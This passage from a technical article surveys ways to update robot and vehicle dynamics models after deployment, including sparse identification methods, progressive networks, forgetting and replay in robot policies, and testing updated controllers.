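where Θ(x) contains the value of every candidate and ξ their coefficients, most of which should be zero. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) applies it to a simulated robot arm and notes that each surviving term corresponds to a specific mechanism, which makes the model easier to inspect than a neural network.

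Quade, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Rapid Model Recovery*, use the following procedure:

1. Rescale every candidate to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Fit all the coefficients at once, with a penalty on large ones.
3. Set every coefficient below a threshold to zero and refit the rest, repeating until the set of terms stops changing.
4. Refit the surviving terms in their original units.

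Rescaling matters because a coefficient's size depends on its units. The coefficient of speed is −0.03, so a threshold of 0.1 would delete it, even though the term changes grip by 0.45 between rest and 15 m/s. If the readings cover those speeds evenly, the rescaled coefficient is −0.13, so the threshold keeps it.

### Repairing a model after a sudden change

When conditions change for a machine in service, only a few terms of its existing model may be affected. Quade and colleagues' method for this case, abrupt-SINDy, starts when predictions diverge from measurements faster than the model's own dynamics can account for. It tries the smallest repair first, refitting the coefficients of the existing terms and then checking whether any of those terms can be removed. If an error remains, it searches the library of candidate terms for unused ones that account for it. The method stops as soon as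 the error is small enough.

For the vehicle, refitting on speeds spread evenly from 0 to 15 m/s changes the constant from 0.45 to 0.375. The errors still follow a trend, and deleting the only term would not help, so the method adds speed as a second term. The result is the true relation, 0.375 − 0.03(v − 7.5), where v is the speed in m/s and 7.5 is its average.

Starting from the old model takes less data than fitting a new one from scratch. The researchers simulated the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model with three variables, and abruptly changed one coefficient. With 25 data points, abrupt-SINDy recovered a more accurate model than a fit from scratch did. The paper gives two inconsistent figures for when the fit from scratch catches up, which correspond to about 25 and about 250 data points. Abrupt-SINDy also tolerated roughly ten times as much noise.

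That test changed a coefficient but didn't add or remove any terms. In a second simulation, the researchers added two new terms to an oscillator. The method found one of them correctly, but in place of −x − 0.25x² it chose −1.26x. The two expressions are nearly equal around x = 1, where the system had settled. The researchers suggest disturbing the system to get data away from that point.

The same problem can arise if the vehicle brakes only between 4 and 6 m/s. Over that range, the formula 0.525 − 0.003v² differs from the true grip by at most 0.003, far less than the 0.036 error of a single 0.2 s brake test, but at 15 m/s the formula gives a grip of −0.15, which is impossible. Extrapolation is risky even with the right term. If the vehicle tests its brakes once at 5 m/s and once at 10 m/s, a straight line through the results gives 0.15 at 15 m/s with a typical error of 0.08, so the true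 grip could easily be 0.07. The engineer needs measurements near the highest speed she will allow.

### Choosing terms while data arrive

Chen, Chen and Wu (2023), in *CEBoosting*, separate the choice of terms from the fitting of their coefficients. For each candidate φ, they calculate its causation entropy, which is how much φ reduces the uncertainty about the model's error r when all the other candidates are already known:

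C = H(r | the other candidates) − H(r | all candidates).

With a Gaussian approximation, this is ½ ln(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the variance left unexplained without φ and s₂ is the variance left unexplained with it. A candidate that halves the unexplained variance scores about 0.35, and a useless one scores about zero.

A short batch of data gives unreliable scores, so the method averages them over successive batches. It waits until the set of candidate terms scoring above a threshold stays the same for several batches (four in the experiments), then fits the coefficients of those terms by least squares and adds them to the old model. In a simulated Lorenz system, one coefficient changed from 28 to 38. After six batches, the correct term scored more than five times as high as any other, and the corrected coefficient was 38.04. The system took about 20 batches to settle into its new behaviour.

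Conditioning on the other candidates prevents the method from choosing a term that merely correlates with the true cause, but it can also make the method miss the true cause. Between 4 and 6 m/s, for example, v and v² carry almost the same information, so each adds very little once the other is known. Both can then score near zero, and the method may choose neither.

Other online versions track coefficients continuously. *On-line learning of dynamic systems* (Pillonetto, Yazdani and Aravkin, 2025) combines SINDy with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate and its uncertainty after each measurement. The method identified a sparse aircraft model from real flight data. *Physics-Aware Sparse Learning and Selective Online Adaptation for Euler-Lagrange Robot Dynamics* (2026) adapts only the part of its robot model that represents forces such as disturbances, and keeps the learned inertia and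 Coriolis terms fixed.

### What fewer terms cost

In Satharasi, Ogri and colleagues' *Adaptive Control with Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026), a controller identifies the terms while it is following a planned path. The update combines the current tracking error with stored data, and a penalty pushes every coefficient towards zero. The researchers tested it on a simulated system with 20 possible coefficients, of which five were truly non-zero. Raising the penalty gave these results:

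| Terms kept | True terms among them | Tracking error | Error in the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 of 5 | 0.0445 | 0.883 |
| 8 | 5 of 5 | 0.0501 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 0.0597 | 0.703 |
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 0.0993 | 1.612 |

Reducing the model from 12 terms to four removed all seven false terms but also a true one, and it increased the tracking error by 34%. Satharasi and colleagues suggest that chattering caused the increase. The penalty pushes with constant strength and reverses direction when a coefficient crosses zero, so the estimates jump back and forth. The missing term may also have contributed. An engineer who wants only accurate tracking under familiar conditions would choose the 12-term model. If she needs to understand the model, the eight-term version may be a better compromise than the four-term one.

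The researchers prove that the errors stay bounded if the stored data are informative enough and the controls can directly influence every state variable. A brake changes the vehicle's speed directly but its position only through its speed, so the proof doesn't cover a braking vehicle whose state includes both.

The proof also assumes that the library contains the true terms. These methods can add only terms that the engineer put in the library before deployment. If grip depends on floor temperature and the library has no temperature term, the regression will leave the error unexplained or attribute it to something that happens to vary with temperature.

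### Adding parts to a neural network

A neural network has no list of candidate terms, but an engineer can add a part that learns what the old network lacks. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, add a whole network for each new task. They freeze the first network, called a column, and place a new one beside it with random starting weights. Each layer of the new column receives the previous layer's values from both:

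h⁽²⁾ᵢ = f(W h⁽²⁾ᵢ₋₁ + U h⁽¹⁾ᵢ₋₁).

Training adjusts W and U, so the new column can reuse the old features or learn its own. The old column's behaviour cannot change, because its weights stay fixed and it receives nothing from the new column.

"Progressive Neural Networks" trained a first column on the video game Pong and a second on a version with noise added to the image. The second column had to learn new low-level visual features, probably because the old filters could not tolerate the noise. When the noisy version came first, the second column could reuse all of the first column's visual features. Training with noise first therefore reduced the need to change the structure later, which also supports varying the conditions in the original training.

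They scored each method by its performance throughout training, relative to a network that learned the new game from scratch. Across the Pong variants, the median was 7% when they retrained only the output layer, 160% when they retrained the whole network and 169% when they added a second column. On other Atari games, the medians were 21%, 110% and 112%. Most of the improvement over retraining only the output layer therefore came from letting the early layers change. Adding a column did only slightly better than retraining the whole network, and its clearer advantage is that it leaves the old policy unchanged.

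A new column doesn't always learn new features. In the Atari tests with the worst transfer, the network relied entirely on old visual features, while in those with the best transfer it combined old features with new ones. The number of parameters also grows with the square of the number of columns, and a person or a program must choose which column to use. For a vehicle with one column for dry floors and another for wet ones, that choice again depends on detecting the grip.

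Smaller additions may be enough, depending on what the old network lacks:

- **A residual module** adds a correction to the old output, a = π_old(x) + r(x). If its last layer starts at zero, the combined policy initially behaves exactly like the old one. The earlier layers of the module should start with random weights, because if every weight is zero, training may never begin. For the vehicle, the engineer can restrict the correction so that it only ever makes braking start earlier.
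- **Added memory** lets the policy combine several brake tests. One test gives the grip at one speed, so a vehicle on the floor with speed-dependent grip has to remember tests at two or more speeds.
- **An added sensor** needs new weights in the first layer, which can start at zero as well. Old recordings lack its readings, so the engineer has to calculate them from other measurements or collect new runs. She also has to decide what the policy does when the sensor fails.
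- **Unfreezing early layers** lets the existing network recover information that those layers discarded, but training may then damage features that other conditions still need.

Recent robot methods add much less than a full column. *CRL-VLA* (2026) describes DMPEL, a 2025 method that gives a robot policy a growing mixture of small expert modules. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes learning new manipulation skills on top of a frozen backbone, with limited replay of old data. Such additions require few resources, but a module that reads only the frozen network's output cannot recover a feature that the network has discarded. These studies also concern new tasks, so they don't show whether an added module would let a controller respond to a physical condition it had ignored.

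### Forgetting

Training a network on new data can erase what it learned from old data. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this on real robot arms. They trained π0.5 on five one-armed tasks in sequence, and separately on five two-armed tasks, then scored it from 0 to 100 on all five tasks in each set.

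| Training | One arm | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| All tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

After the fifth one-armed task, the policy without replay scored 20 on the first task and 0 on the second. Replay mixes stored demonstrations from earlier tasks into each stage of training. Keeping 2% of the demonstrations was enough to prevent forgetting on average, but they also had to appear often enough in training. When only 5% of the training batches came from storage, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21 points.

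Large pretrained policies need less replay than small ones. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares the two in LIBERO simulations. When replaying 2% of the old data, π0 and GR00T N1.5 lost about 10 to 20 percentage points of success on earlier tasks, while small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. Without replay, the large models also forgot. In one group of tasks, GR00T reached 96% success on newly learned tasks but lost an average of 75 points on them as it learned others. A few steps of further training quickly restored much of the lost performance, so low scores don't prove that the network has lost the underlying features.

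*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting without such replay. In that study, large robot policies learn from their own actions by reinforcement learning, and training changes them only through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights. The GR00T result came from imitating new demonstrations, so the two results don't conflict. But the reinforcement-learning study leaves tests on physical robots to future work, so Zhu and colleagues' results are the better guide for an engineer who plans to fine-tune a real robot on demonstrations.

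### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things, which is a problem even when forgetting old tasks is acceptable. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues report that networks trained with standard methods on a long sequence of tasks gradually get worse at learning new ones. They address this by regularly replacing a few little-used units with freshly initialised ones.

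The newer robot studies did not run into this problem. In Zhu and colleagues' single-arm tests, the policy without replay scored an average of 11.6 points higher on each new task than a policy trained on that task alone. *Simple Recipe Works* also reports strong plasticity. But five tasks are far fewer than a robot might learn over years of updates. The engineer can check for loss of plasticity by training the deployed network and a saved copy of the original on the same new data. If the original learns faster, she should restart from it.

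### Good predictions and a crashed car

*Locally Weighted Regression Pseudo-Rehearsal for Online Learning of Vehicle Dynamics* (Williams, Goldfain and colleagues, 2019) shows why a structural change or online update needs more than a test on recorded data. The researchers used a neural network to predict the motion of a one-fifth-scale car. During 100 slow clockwise laps, ordinary gradient descent reduced the network's average prediction error from 0.79 to 0.36. But on recorded anticlockwise laps, the updated network had an error of 0.97, compared with 0.67 for the original.

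Their own method generates artificial examples of the manoeuvres in the original training data. A second model, which adapts locally and forgets little, supplies the right outputs for them. Each update combines the gradients from recent driving and from these examples, and gives less weight to recent driving whenever the combined step would increase the error on the examples. This method also reached 0.36 on the clockwise laps, but its error on the anticlockwise ones was only 0.53.

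When the networks controlled a simulated car, the one with ordinary updates failed after one lap, typically by taking a turn too fast and rolling over. The unchanged network completed all ten laps at 34.8 s per lap, and the network updated with the researchers' method completed them at 32.0 s per lap. Yet ordinary updates had given slightly better predictions than the researchers' method in recorded driving on a muddy track (an error of 1.29 against 1.33), so choosing between the two by that error would have favored the one that crashed the simulated car.

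She therefore has to test the new version while it controls the vehicle. She can first let it make predictions while the old controller drives, then give it control at low speed, and finally use virtual obstacles at higher speeds. The tests need to include the conditions the old version handled well. If she needs 300 trials without a failure for each version, monthly changes require 3,600 trials a year. She also has to recalibrate any monitor that reads the network's internal values.

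### Later changes or a larger model from the start

An engineer can avoid many later changes by giving the model more terms, sensors and memory before deployment. The brake-distance error would not have occurred if the vehicle's model had included speed from the start and its training runs had covered speeds up to 15 m/s. Including speed would not have helped if every training run had been at 5 m/s.

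The LIBERO comparison partly separates the effect of network size from that of broad training data. With 20% of the old data available for replay, the π0 architecture trained from scratch forgot almost nothing, while a small policy lost 19 percentage points. Their success rates on new tasks were similar, at 65.5% and 67.8%. Pretraining π0 on images, text and robot data raised its success rate on new tasks to 86.3%, and also reduced forgetting when less replay data was available. The two architectures differ in more than size, but the results suggest that broad training data matter at least as much as a large network.

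None of these studies directly compares a larger initial model with a smaller one whose structure changes later. The larger model is usually safer for conditions the engineer can foresee, because she can test it once before anyone depends on it. However, it costs more to train, may run too slowly on the vehicle's computer, and can still lack input from a sensor needed to detect something nobody considered. In those cases the model's structure still has to change later, but not necessarily while the vehicle is driving.

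For most controllers, the engineer should let the vehicle adjust coefficients within tested limits and report errors that its model can't explain. She can then add the missing term, sensor or module offline. If the errors grow with speed, the vehicle should slow down in the meantime. At 5 m/s, for example, the model with a constant grip of 0.45 predicts a stopping distance of 2.8 m, slightly more than the 2.6 m the vehicle needs.
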